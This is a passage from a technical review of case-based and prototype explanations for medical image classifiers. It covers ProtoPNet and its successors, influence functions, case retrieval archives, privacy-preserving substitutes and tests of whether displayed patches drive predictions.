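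The embedding may also have lost a property that the doctor can see in both images. An ordinary classifier averages its 49 cell vectors, so a disease that fills ten cells instead of five shifts the average roughly twice as far, and its extent can affect the distance between the images. But the average does not depend on how the vectors are arranged, so a difference between left and right can affect the average only if the individual vectors already reflect that difference through their wide receptive fields. A doctor might therefore notice the same asymmetry in both images even though it did not affect the distance between them. Averaging also dilutes a lesion that fills only one cell, and *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports a loss of this kind in chest X-rays.

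### Typical whole images inside the network

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits by comparing them with prototypes of whole images. An encoder compresses each 28-by-28-pixel image into an embedding of 40 numbers, and the network computes the squared distance from this embedding to each of 15 prototypes. The logit for each digit is a weighted sum of these distances.

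In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others. An image at a squared distance of 1.0 from the prototype for "3" and 2.5 from the prototype for "5" gets logits of −1.0 and −2.5. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "3" is 0.82. In the version Li and colleagues trained, the network learns the weights and all 15 distances contribute to every class, so the closest prototype alone does not determine the label.

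A decoder turns each prototype's 40 numbers back into a picture. Training lowers a total of four terms:

- the classification error;
- the difference between each training image and its reconstruction by the decoder;
- the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image;
- the squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype.

The third term keeps prototypes close to real images so that they decode into realistic pictures, and the fourth makes them cover the whole training set. The network reached 99.22% accuracy on test digits, compared with 99.23% for a comparable ordinary network.

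The distances are built-in explanations. The decoded picture is only an illustration, because the network does not use it to predict. Digits are small, centred and simple, so a decoder can redraw them well. But a 10 by 10 pixel lesion covers only 0.2% of a 224 by 224 scan, so leaving it out would hardly raise the reconstruction error. A prototype for a diseased scan could then decode into a picture that looks healthy.

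Santiago and colleagues do not need a decoder because they show real photographs of skin lesions. Their network has a global branch, which compares an embedding of the whole image with whole-image prototypes, and a local branch, which scores patch prototypes much as ProtoPNet does. Training starts with ten prototypes of each type per diagnosis, and the final weights combine the similarity scores from both branches.

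Santiago and colleagues trained the network on a public set of 25,331 images with eight diagnoses, holding out 20% for evaluation. With DenseNet169 as the underlying network, balanced accuracy (the share of images classified correctly for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses) was 74.3% for the global branch alone, 72.1% for the local branch alone and 75.0% for both together. The ordinary classifier reached 74.7%. The global branch beat the local one with four of the five underlying networks they tried, which suggests that the local branch missed some useful context. They report the best of several settings for each network, so differences of half a point mean little.

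To explain a diagnosis, the software finds the closest whole-image prototype of the predicted class and retrieves the most similar training images from that prototype's group. The similarity to the prototype is part of the logit, but the retrieved images are not, so showing a different image from the same group would not change the prediction.

### Which training images shaped the prediction

A training image can matter to a prediction without resembling the new image, because it helped to set the network's weights. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate what would happen to a prediction if a training image were missing, without training the network again. For a training image z and a new image t, the influence is:

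influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases, and ∇L(t) does the same for the new image. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and its inverse H⁻¹ converts the gradient for one image into a shift in the weights. The raised T means the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the products.

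The influence of z on t is the rate at which the loss on t changes as z gets more weight in training. Removing z from a set of n images lowers its weight by 1/n, so the expected change in the loss is −influence/n. If the change is positive, the loss on t rises without z, which means z was helping.

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example learned its single weight, 2, from 1,000 images, including A, labeled "diseased", and B, labeled "healthy", and that H is 0.1. If the new patient is diseased, the gradients are −0.119 for the new image, −0.128 for A and −0.080 for B. Removing A would raise the loss on the new image by 0.119 × 0.128 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.00015, and removing B would raise it by about 0.0001. The loss is 0.127 with both images included, so removing either one alone would barely change it. B helped despite its opposite label because increasing the weight lowers the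 predicted probability of disease for B and raises it for the new image.

Koh and Liang found the same effect in a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish showed dogs that looked very different from the fish. A doctor shown a healthy scan as the reason for a diagnosis of disease would probably think it was a mistake.

To test the formula, Koh and Liang removed training images one at a time and retrained the model each time. For a simple linear classifier of digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86. That network had 2,616 weights, while medical classifiers have millions.

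The estimate also assumes that the change in the training set is small. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the estimate can become inaccurate when a whole group of images is removed, and they propose a correction that improved it for linear models. This matters in medicine because a single hospital or scanner may supply thousands of images.

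Koh and Liang found a small influential group in a medical example using patient records instead of images. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing children from the data until only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next case. This kind of result helps a developer find faults in the training data. It explains post hoc how the model got its weights, but it does not mark anything in a new scan.

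### Splitting the logit among the training images

Representer points offer a more direct link to the logit. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions the logit for a class is a sum with one term for every training image:

logit(t) = α(1) × f(1)·f(t) + α(2) × f(2)·f(t) + …

Here f(t) and f(1) are the last-layer embeddings of the new image and the first training image. The product f(1)·f(t) multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the embeddings are long and point the same way. The weight α(1) is −1/(2λn) times the rate at which the loss on the first training image changes with its logit for the class. The constant λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights in the final layer. In a standard classifier, α is positive for training images of that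 class and negative for all others, and its magnitude is largest for images that the network fits poorly.

A training image therefore contributes a lot only if it resembles the new image in the embedding and has a large α. Images with negative contributions can be informative too. When a network classified an antelope as a deer, Yeh and colleagues looked at the training images that counted most against "antelope". Many of them showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal.

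The sum is exact only if training included the penalty on the final layer and continued until small changes in the weights no longer altered the total loss. For an existing network that was not trained this way, developers refit the final layer to imitate the original outputs. Yeh and colleagues did this in less than a minute for a network that classifies ordinary photographs, and the sum correlated almost perfectly with the original output.

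*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, suggests that representer points could count as built-in because they require this training setup. The network still computes the logit from its weights, and the sum is another way of writing the result. The sum includes every training image, so if there are 25,000, the three that fit on a screen may contribute only a small part of the logit. A display could report that share. The contributions also don't show what would happen if an image were removed, because retraining would change the other weights and the embeddings.

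### Testing whether the examples fit the prediction

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of choosing the most relevant training example. One test replaced the trained model with a version that had random weights. A ranking of examples that hardly changes does not depend on what the model learned. Another test checked whether the top example has the label that the model predicted. A third merged the original classes into two large ones, such as "animal" and "vehicle", and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test image, because a frog is a poor explanation of why a cat is an animal. Similarly, a basal cell carcinoma would be a poor explanation of why a melanoma is malignant.

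| How the example is chosen | Depends on the trained model? | Same label as the prediction | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the raw inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance over all layers | Not on every dataset | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

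The scores are average success rates on image, text and table datasets, none of them medical. Retrieval usually uses distance in the last layer. With that method, about one example in eight had a different label from the prediction. When the labels were broad, more than a third of the examples came from a different original class.

Influence functions scored poorly because they kept choosing the same few training examples with very large gradients, whatever the new case was. That is a practical problem when displaying examples, but it doesn't mean the influence estimates were wrong. A training example with the opposite label can still have helped. Gradient similarity scored high for matching labels partly because it uses the label of each training example. In a linear model with two classes, the label-dependent part of its formula is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ.

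Agreement between the retrieved images and the predicted class may also be least reliable when the prediction is wrong. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) studied handwritten digits in the Indian Kannada script and found that plain nearest neighbours fitted the predicted class less well when the prediction was wrong. The paper's method instead selects training images that are more typical of the predicted class. This makes the explanation more consistent, but in a clinic the inconsistency could be a useful warning, and removing it might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

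Sharing a label is also a weak form of similarity. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes a stricter test for chest CT. It compares only scans with the same diagnosis and checks whether the retrieved neighbours also share density, shape (such as nodular or patchy) and distribution (such as focal or diffuse). A language model extracted these attributes from the radiology reports. The test can show that neighbours look alike in ways a radiologist would name, but not that a classifier used those attributes.

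### Archives and working systems

A similar scan helps a doctor only if its diagnosis is right. Spada and colleagues argue that retrieved cases need a confirmed diagnosis, ideally from tissue, microbiology or genetic tests, together with documented follow-up. Most archives fall well short of this standard. *Content-Based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-Inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging* notes that medical images seldom have annotations and that the information stored with them is often inconsistent or has been removed for privacy.

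Denner and colleagues tested retrieval on an archive of more than 1.6 million X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images, combined from four public collections and covering 161 diseases or abnormalities and 24 anatomical classes. With BiomedCLIP, the best model they tested, the first result belonged to the same class as the new image in 59.4% of searches. When every class counted equally, the figure was 24.0%. The models found anatomical structures more reliably than diseases. In classes with enough images, performance rose until the archive held about 1,000 images per class and then levelled off.

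A system can do better on a narrow task it was trained for. X-MIR was trained to retrieve chest X-rays showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal lungs. The first image it returned matched the query's class in 95.4% of searches on that task and 47.8% on the broad archive.

Retrieval scores can be too high if the images with and without disease come from different sources, because a network may then match images by hospital or scanner rather than by disease. *nnFoundation* (2026) identifies this flaw in an existing benchmark for tumour retrieval and adds a test in which breasts with and without a tumour come from the same dataset. The test also groups tumours into three volume ranges to measure whether the retrieved tumours are similar in size.

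Siemens Healthineers sells a system that retrieves similar cases for radiologists, although Spada and colleagues write that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested it. The radiologist marks a region on a lung CT scan, and the software searches more than 800 cases of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame and scar the lungs. The cases cover 78 diagnoses, with an average of only about ten cases each, and the software doesn't consider normal scans. The first result shared at least one CT pattern with the marked region in 45 of 61 uses (74%), the second in 34% and the third in 46%. Because the search starts from a region that the radiologist chose, it can't show what a classifier responded to in the whole scan.

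The tool in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* runs from a button in the hospital's image viewer. The radiologist selects an MRI slice that clearly shows the abnormality, and the tool ranks 77 verified diseases of the eye and its socket by similarity. Both tools help a doctor find comparable cases but don't make a diagnosis, so trials of them test whether similar cases help doctors, not whether an explanation is faithful.

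### Privacy and generated substitutes

Retrieval displays images of real patients, and removing the names does not make those images anonymous. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) cites a network that searched more than a million chest X-rays for other images of the same patient, and its top result was correct in 97.6% of cases. Spada and colleagues add that rare findings and series of scans over time make patients easier to identify. This also complicates the explanation, because if bones and body shape identify a patient so well, a retrieval system may rank images partly by anatomy unrelated to the disease.

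One way to protect patients' privacy is to alter the image before showing it. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires that the altered image be readable to a doctor, protect the patient, and keep the evidence that made it a useful explanation. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, separate the features that identify the patient from the medical ones and replace the identifying features with synthetic ones. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) describes a method that masks the identifying regions and has a generative model redraw the image, guided by medical features from the original.

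The alteration can also remove medical evidence. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) anonymised chest X-rays by replacing a small part of each image's embedding with a mixture from other patients and decoding the result. They then trained networks to decide whether two X-rays taken at different times came from the same patient. The best network had an area under the curve of 0.974 on the original images and 0.791 after anonymisation, so patients were harder to recognise but far from anonymous.

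Paul and colleagues also trained a disease classifier on the anonymised images. Its mean area under the curve was 0.786, compared with 0.798 for a classifier trained on images that had passed through the same kind of encoder and decoder without anonymisation. The drop in area under the curve was larger for emphysema, at 0.034. Emphysema is a diffuse, low-contrast change in lung texture, and they suspect that the smooth alterations made by anonymisation interfere with it. A whole image should also be more useful than a patch for this kind of finding.

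In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images, so a doctor at one hospital cannot retrieve a similar case from another. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) proposes showing a synthetic example instead. A synthetic image does not come from a real patient, so it has no confirmed diagnosis or follow-up.

The classifier was also not trained on the altered or synthetic image, which may lie elsewhere in the embedding than the case it replaces. Developers can check this by passing the substitute through the classifier and comparing its logit and its distance from the new image with the original's. If either differs much, the substitute gives the doctor a different explanation.

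## Why a matching patch may not explain the whole image

Some limits of a displayed patch come from the network's design, regardless of its training images. In ProtoPNet and most of its successors, a similarity score can depend on far more of the image than the patch shows, and max pooling keeps only the highest score for each prototype, however many places match. These limits matter most for whole-image decisions, where the evidence may lie in several places or in the relation between them.

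### The pixels behind the box

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) examined the mean receptive field of the convolutional networks used to build prototype networks. This is the share of an image's pixels that can influence a cell of the feature map, averaged over all cells. It was 100% for most of the networks, and the lowest value was about 70%, for VGG19. The displayed box, however, encloses the top 5% of the enlarged similarity map.

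When the mean receptive field is 100%, each of the 49 cells can depend on every pixel. Suppose the best match for a prototype of an enlarged heart lies at the left border of the heart on a chest X-ray. The box shows about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, but the cell's vector could also reflect the width of the chest, a pacemaker on the other side or a text marker in the corner. The same is true of the training patch beside it, because projection copies the vector of one cell, which can depend on the whole training image. A score of 3.0 might therefore come partly from similarities between the two X-rays that neither patch shows.

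Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence, so the box may still cover the area that contributed most. Le and colleagues conclude that developers who want a faithful display must adjust the encoder, the part of the network that produces the feature map, until its features are strictly local.

### Why enlarging the map does not guarantee the position

The software places the box in proportion to the best match's position in the grid, so the box for a match in the sixth of seven columns goes six sevenths of the way across the image. Carmichael and colleagues point out that this rule is the same for every network, so it cannot reflect what the layers between the pixels and the grid cells do.

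Their counterexample is a network that transposes its feature map, swapping its rows and columns. Suppose the best match is in row 2, column 6, near the upper right of the image. After the swap, the same vector is in row 6, column 2. The map still contains the same 49 similarity scores, so the highest score and the logits do not change. But the box moves to the lower left, over pixels that may have had no part in the match.

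Ordinary convolutional layers do not swap rows and columns, and they keep each cell's receptive field centred roughly on the square the software assigns to it, which is probably why many boxes look sensible. However, if the receptive field covers the whole image, its centre is weak evidence of where the cell's information came from. Training does not correct this, since ProtoPNet's clustering and separation losses do not depend on where in the image a matching cell lies.

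### One bright spot or twenty

In the earlier example of a breast-mass network with six prototypes, the best match scored 3.0 and the probability of malignancy was 0.90.

Suppose the 3.0 came from a single bright spot that fills one cell. A second image has twenty such spots, each in its own cell and each scoring 3.0. Max pooling keeps only the highest score, which is still 3.0. If the extra spots do not match any of the other five prototypes better than the first image did, all six scores and the logits stay the same. The probability is again 0.90, and the display shows one spot beside one training patch for both patients.

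If two feature maps contain the same distinct vectors, every possible prototype has the same highest score on both, no matter how often or where each vector occurs. The logits are then the same too, so better prototypes or different final weights would not separate the two images. If each cell depends only on its own patch of the image, an eye with one haemorrhage and an eye with 21 in every quadrant could therefore get the same grade.

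Real spots are never identical, so the best match among twenty spots will usually be a little closer than the match for a single spot. The score might rise from 3.0 to 3.3. The number of spots can therefore affect the prediction, but the doctor would see the higher score as a closer resemblance.

### Local features or context

The twenty spots change nothing only if each cell's vector depends only on its own spot. With a wide receptive field, a cell in the middle of a cluster can have a different vector from a cell on an isolated spot, and the prototype can match one better than the other. Under max pooling, a model with local cell vectors cannot use count, spread, size or symmetry, except through the weak effect of having more chances to match. If the vectors carry context, the model may use all of these, but the displayed patch leaves out part of what affected the match.

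The problem remains with a receptive field of intermediate size. If each cell depended on a quarter of the retina, its vector could reflect how many haemorrhages that quarter contains. But an accurate box would then have to enclose the whole quarter, and the doctor would be comparing two large regions with many features in common. The network could still combine the four quarters only by taking the best match.

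Some designs, like the mammogram network BRAIxProtoPNet++, add context through a separate branch that processes the whole image. As Le and colleagues note, such a branch bypasses the comparison with prototypes, so the prototype explanation does not cover its contribution, even if every box is in the right place.

### Rules that let the count matter

Developers can replace max pooling with a rule that accounts for several matches. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes the rule in ProtoPool, a network whose classes share prototypes. This rule subtracts the average similarity from the highest, to favour prototypes that match in only one place. The table applies four rules to a 49-cell feature map in which each spot scores 3.0 and every other cell scores 0.

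| Rule | One spot | Five spots | Twenty spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (ProtoPNet) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Average of the five highest | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Average of all 49 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Highest minus average (ProtoPool) | 2.94 | 2.69 | 1.78 |

IAIA-BL averages the nine highest of its 196 cell scores, so the number of matching cells affects the result only up to nine. Averaging all the cells removes this limit. ProtoPool's rule lowers the score as the disease spreads, which may suit a feature found in one place, such as a bird's beak, but would be a poor choice for haemorrhages.

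None of the four rules depends on where the spots are, but the quadrant criterion for severe diabetic eye disease does. An eye with 21 haemorrhages in every quadrant meets it, while an eye with 120 in only two quadrants does not. If every haemorrhage adds the same positive amount, averaging gives the second eye the higher score, so any threshold that labels the first eye severe also labels the second one severe. To apply the criterion, a network would have to score each quadrant separately and base its answer on the lowest score.

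A network can also score relations directly. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a classifier with prototypes for individual parts of an object and for pairs of parts. The logit is a sum in which each term depends only on the patches credited with it, and a pair's term is credited to both parts jointly. The network also multiplies each single-part term by the share of the object that the part covers. If the two breasts were such a pair, a display could show that the relation between them changed the score. AsymMirai, which predicts breast cancer risk from localised left-right differences, has one such relation built in.

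### PixPNet: shorter networks and exact boxes

The most direct way to address the receptive-field problem is to make the receptive field small. PixPNet, by Carmichael and colleagues, takes its feature map from an earlier layer of a standard network, before the receptive field has grown to cover the image. An algorithm works out exactly which pixels can influence each cell, and the display marks them. In the heatmap, each pixel gets the highest similarity score of any cell that depends on it. Each class has ten prototypes, and its logit is the sum of their scores.

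They tested the method on 200 bird species. To check the heatmaps, they started from an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap ranked highest. If the heatmap is good, the prototype's similarity score returns to its original value after only a few pixels are restored.

| Mean receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, exact mapping | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
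|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

In the network with the 9.7% receptive field, the enlarged map ranked the relevant pixels so poorly that the score did not recover until 84% of the image had been restored. The exact mapping did better in this test on every network tried.

Accuracy falls as the receptive field shrinks. The most accurate version of PixPNet reached 81.8%, but its mean receptive field was 100% of the image, so it was no more local than the networks it was meant to replace. Smaller receptive fields also made the prototypes less stable. When Carmichael and colleagues added noise to the images, 64% of the matches stayed on the same part of the bird with a receptive field of 70.4%, compared with 45% with a receptive field of 9.7%.

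ProtoPNet's best published accuracy on these birds is 80.2%, but this figure is not directly comparable with PixPNet's. ProtoPNet classified images that people had cropped to the bird, which makes the task easier, and its developers used test accuracy to guide training. PixPNet used uncropped images and a separate validation set. Carmichael and colleagues did not report an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the same task, so the results do not show how much accuracy the whole approach loses.

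### BagNet: averaging the evidence from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a network without prototypes that classifies images using only evidence from small patches. BagNet modifies ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, by replacing most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions. This limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. A linear classifier turns each patch's feature vector into evidence for every class, and the logit for a class is the average of its evidence over all patches.

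The heatmap of this evidence shows exactly how the patches add up to the prediction. With 33-pixel patches, BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The figure was 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, and 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary network. BagNet was also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

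When a classifier averages evidence across patches, its decision depends on how many patches match but not on how they are arranged. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the frame and saddle do not affect how much evidence each wheel adds.

How much accuracy a classifier loses without wider context depends on the disease. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) compares BagNet and ResNet-50 on photographs of the retina measuring 512 by 512 pixels. BagNet's patches were 33 pixels across, while ResNet-50's receptive field was 427 pixels across. Their accuracy was nearly the same for grading diabetic eye disease (0.859 for BagNet and 0.857 for ResNet-50), but BagNet's was lower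 for grading macular degeneration (0.745 against 0.782), a disease of the central retina whose lesions tend to be larger.

The tie on diabetic eye disease barely tests whether small patches are enough to identify severe disease, the grade that depends on spread. About 73% of the images showed no disease and only 3% were severe, so a network that could not apply the quadrant criterion would lose little accuracy. The result does suggest that small patches are enough to detect and roughly grade the disease.

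To restore some context, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens added self-attention, which mixes information from other cells into each cell's vector. With BagNet as the base, accuracy on macular degeneration rose from 0.745 to 0.768. The final map still adds up exactly to the logit, but the evidence at one spot can now depend on other spots in the same window, so part of the original problem returns.

Doctors also want different amounts of context for different findings. In *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025), clinicians preferred a close view of calcifications but a wide or full view for an enlarged aorta, which they judge by comparing sizes. One clinician made the same point about enlarged hearts. The computer models likewise detected calcifications better in high-resolution images and enlarged aortas better in smaller ones, where the receptive field covers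 more of the chest.

### Proto-BagNets: small prototypes for retinal scans

Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues combined BagNet with prototypes in *This actually looks like that*. Their network, Proto-BagNet, detects drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The scans measure 496 by 496 pixels, and each prototype corresponds to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The network has five prototypes for drusen and five for healthy tissue. It averages each prototype's five best matches and adds up the averages for each class.

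An ordinary ProtoPNet was also trained on the same scans. Its receptive field, drawn as a box, covered almost the whole retina, so a doctor could not tell from it where the evidence lay.

| Network | Test accuracy | Area under the curve | Drusen scans missed, of 248 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 2 |
| BagNet without prototypes | 0.988 | 0.999 | 6 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1 |
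| Proto-BagNet | 0.968 | 0.992 | 15 |

A network that misses 15 diseased scans instead of one or two is clearly worse on a task that the others have nearly solved, although Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable. The small receptive field explains only part of the gap, since the BagNet without prototypes missed six. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute some of the loss to design choices that make the prototypes easier to interpret, such as the penalties that keep them sparse and distinct.

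An ophthalmologist marked the drusen on 40 test scans, and 84% of the patches that best matched the drusen prototypes contained marked drusen. To check whether the rest of the scan affected the prediction, Djoumessi and colleagues hid everything except each prototype's five best matches. With ten prototypes, this left at most 50 patches visible, or 22% of the scan. The area under the curve was 0.9918 on the masked scans and 0.9916 on the full scans.

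This result follows largely from the design, because pixels outside a patch cannot affect its score. In a further test, also hiding the patches that matched a drusen prototype lowered the predicted probability of drusen on diseased scans by 0.42 on average.

Drusen suit this method because they are small enough to fit into one patch, and a single one is evidence for the label. Djoumessi and colleagues point out that other tasks and image resolutions may need a different receptive field. Because the score averages only the five best matches, a scan with five well-matched drusen would score about the same as one with thirty. This would make it hard to grade how extensive the drusen are, but it doesn't affect detecting them.

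### MedicalPatchNet: independent patches on chest X-rays

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) makes the patches independent by cutting up the image before it enters the network. It divides a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 squares of 64 by 64 pixels. The same standard network, EfficientNetV2-S, classifies each square separately, and the average of the 64 logits gives the prediction. A pixel can therefore affect only the logit of its own square, whichever network is used. The method displays a map of positive and negative evidence, without prototypes or training images.

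MedicalPatchNet was trained on 223,414 X-rays with 14 labels and compared with EfficientNetV2-S applied to the whole image. Over all 14 labels, the mean area under the curve was 0.902 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.911 for the whole-image network. Over the ten labels for which radiologists had outlined the findings, it was 0.907 and 0.908. With ConvNeXt as the base network, the patch version reached 0.898 and the whole-image version 0.899.

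Pneumonia was the exception. The area under the curve rose from 0.815 with 64-pixel patches to 0.906 with 256-pixel patches, which suggests that useful evidence extends beyond a small square. However, only about 14 of the 668 test images showed pneumonia, so both figures are imprecise.

The patch network did about as well on enlarged hearts, even though no square shows both the heart and the full width of the chest. Averaging could explain this. Suppose each square of heart adds 1.0 to the total and each square of lung subtracts 0.5. The total is then positive whenever the heart covers more than half as many squares as the lungs, so the network would be comparing their areas even though no single square shows enough to compare them. Wienholt and colleagues did not test whether their network does this. If it does, the explanation is the whole map, and a doctor who looked only at the strongest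 square would miss it.

The localisation test measured how often the highest point of the map fell inside the area that a radiologist had outlined. The rate was 48.5% for MedicalPatchNet and 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a widely used post-hoc heatmap method, applied to the ordinary network. A radiologist reached 81.4%. Grad-CAM did better on overlap between the whole highlighted area and the outline, scoring 0.227 against 0.164 in cases where the finding was present and both the map and the outline marked something. These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness. MedicalPatchNet's map is faithful by construction, down to the level of a square.

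Wienholt and colleagues can make the map less blocky by shifting the image a few pixels, running the network again and averaging the maps. However, only the original, blocky map adds up to the logit, because the shifted squares did not produce the prediction.

The network cannot combine distant findings, such as an enlarged heart and shadows in both lungs, which together suggest fluid congestion. A difference that affects the whole film, such as a manufacturer's contrast processing, would raise or lower the evidence in every square and leave no visible mark on the map. The map shows where the evidence lies, but not which feature inside a square produced it.

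In the same study, Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on the chest X-rays with default settings. ProtoPNet's mean area under the curve was 0.502, no better than guessing, and PIP-Net made usable predictions for only two of the 14 labels. The researchers suggest that max pooling is poorly suited to findings like an enlarged heart, and that both networks are set up for one label per image, while X-rays often have several. They did not test these explanations separately. Kim and colleagues reached 0.792 with fixed-patch prototypes on another collection of X-rays with 14 labels, so the training settings are probably the larger cause of the poor results.

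### What a network could use and what it does use

A network's design determines what could affect its predictions. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches cannot compare the left breast with the right, however it is trained. This can make its heatmaps useful. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, ophthalmologists worked with a sparse version of BagNet. A wide receptive field is less conclusive, because a network that could use the whole image may still rely on small details.

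Brendel and Bethge found signs of this in ordinary networks trained on photographs. They scrambled images in a way that keeps local textures but destroys overall shape, which makes the objects hard for people to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also blanked out patches one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the total with the change from blanking them all at once. The two agree when the patches contribute independently. For VGG-16, they agreed closely when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, although its receptive field is much larger.

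Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image and were less sensitive to the loss of small patches. After Brendel and Bethge blanked the 100 small squares that BagNet ranked highest, about 13% of the image, the average probability of the leading class was 0.19 for VGG-16 and 0.39 for ResNet-152. Two networks can therefore differ in how much context they use even when both can depend on most of the image, and only tests on the trained network can measure that use.

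When MedicalPatchNet is as accurate as an ordinary network on a label, local evidence is enough to predict that label in those images. The ordinary network may still have reached the same answers in a different way, for example by comparing the heart's size with the chest's, while MedicalPatchNet combined evidence from separate patches.

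## Experiments on whether the displayed match drives the prediction

ProtoPNet computes its label from the similarity scores by simple arithmetic, so the uncertain part of its explanation is the step from the image to the scores. A doctor looking at the box will probably assume that the tissue inside it produced the score, and that the network matched that tissue to the prototype for a reason a person would recognise. Researchers test these assumptions by altering an image or a prototype and measuring how the scores or the label change. Most of the experiments use photographs of birds and cars, the standard test images for prototype networks, and only a few use medical images.

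### Birds and cars: changing the image outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only the pixels outside the box. For each test image, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew its box, in this case around the top 10% of the enlarged similarity map. They then used software to search for small changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the box enclosed everything the match depended on, no such change could lower the score.

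They tested four networks that identify 200 bird species, namely ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, ProtoTree and TesNet. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and TesNet measures similarity by projecting a cell's vector onto the prototype instead of by distance. The box shift in the table is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that is covered by only one of them.

| Network | Box shift | Drop in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
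|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

When software altered an image only outside the box marking the match, in order to lower one prototype's score, ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its score. Accuracy also fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, although the software was not trying to lower it. On photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's score dropped by 28.4%. When the researchers built ProtoPNet on VGG-16, a network with a smaller receptive field, the score dropped by only 7.0% on birds.

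A search can miss the most damaging change, so the true dependence on outside pixels may be larger than these figures indicate. But the search selects for damaging changes, and ordinary differences between photographs would usually have less effect.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a two-part remedy. First, the network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and a penalty discourages differences between the two similarity maps. Second, software covers or disturbs one to six rectangles in half of the training images with grey or random noise. With both parts, the drop in ProtoPNet's score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7% and the box shift from 24.0% to 8.5%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed the same. The rectangles alone reduced the drop to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%.

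The remedy worked less well on other models. ProtoPool's score still dropped by 8.4%, and a strong penalty lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by ten points. The second pass also made training take about 40% longer. Because the training does not narrow the receptive field, it can reduce the network's reliance on pixels outside the displayed match but cannot rule it out on a new kind of image.

### Birds and cars: deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest

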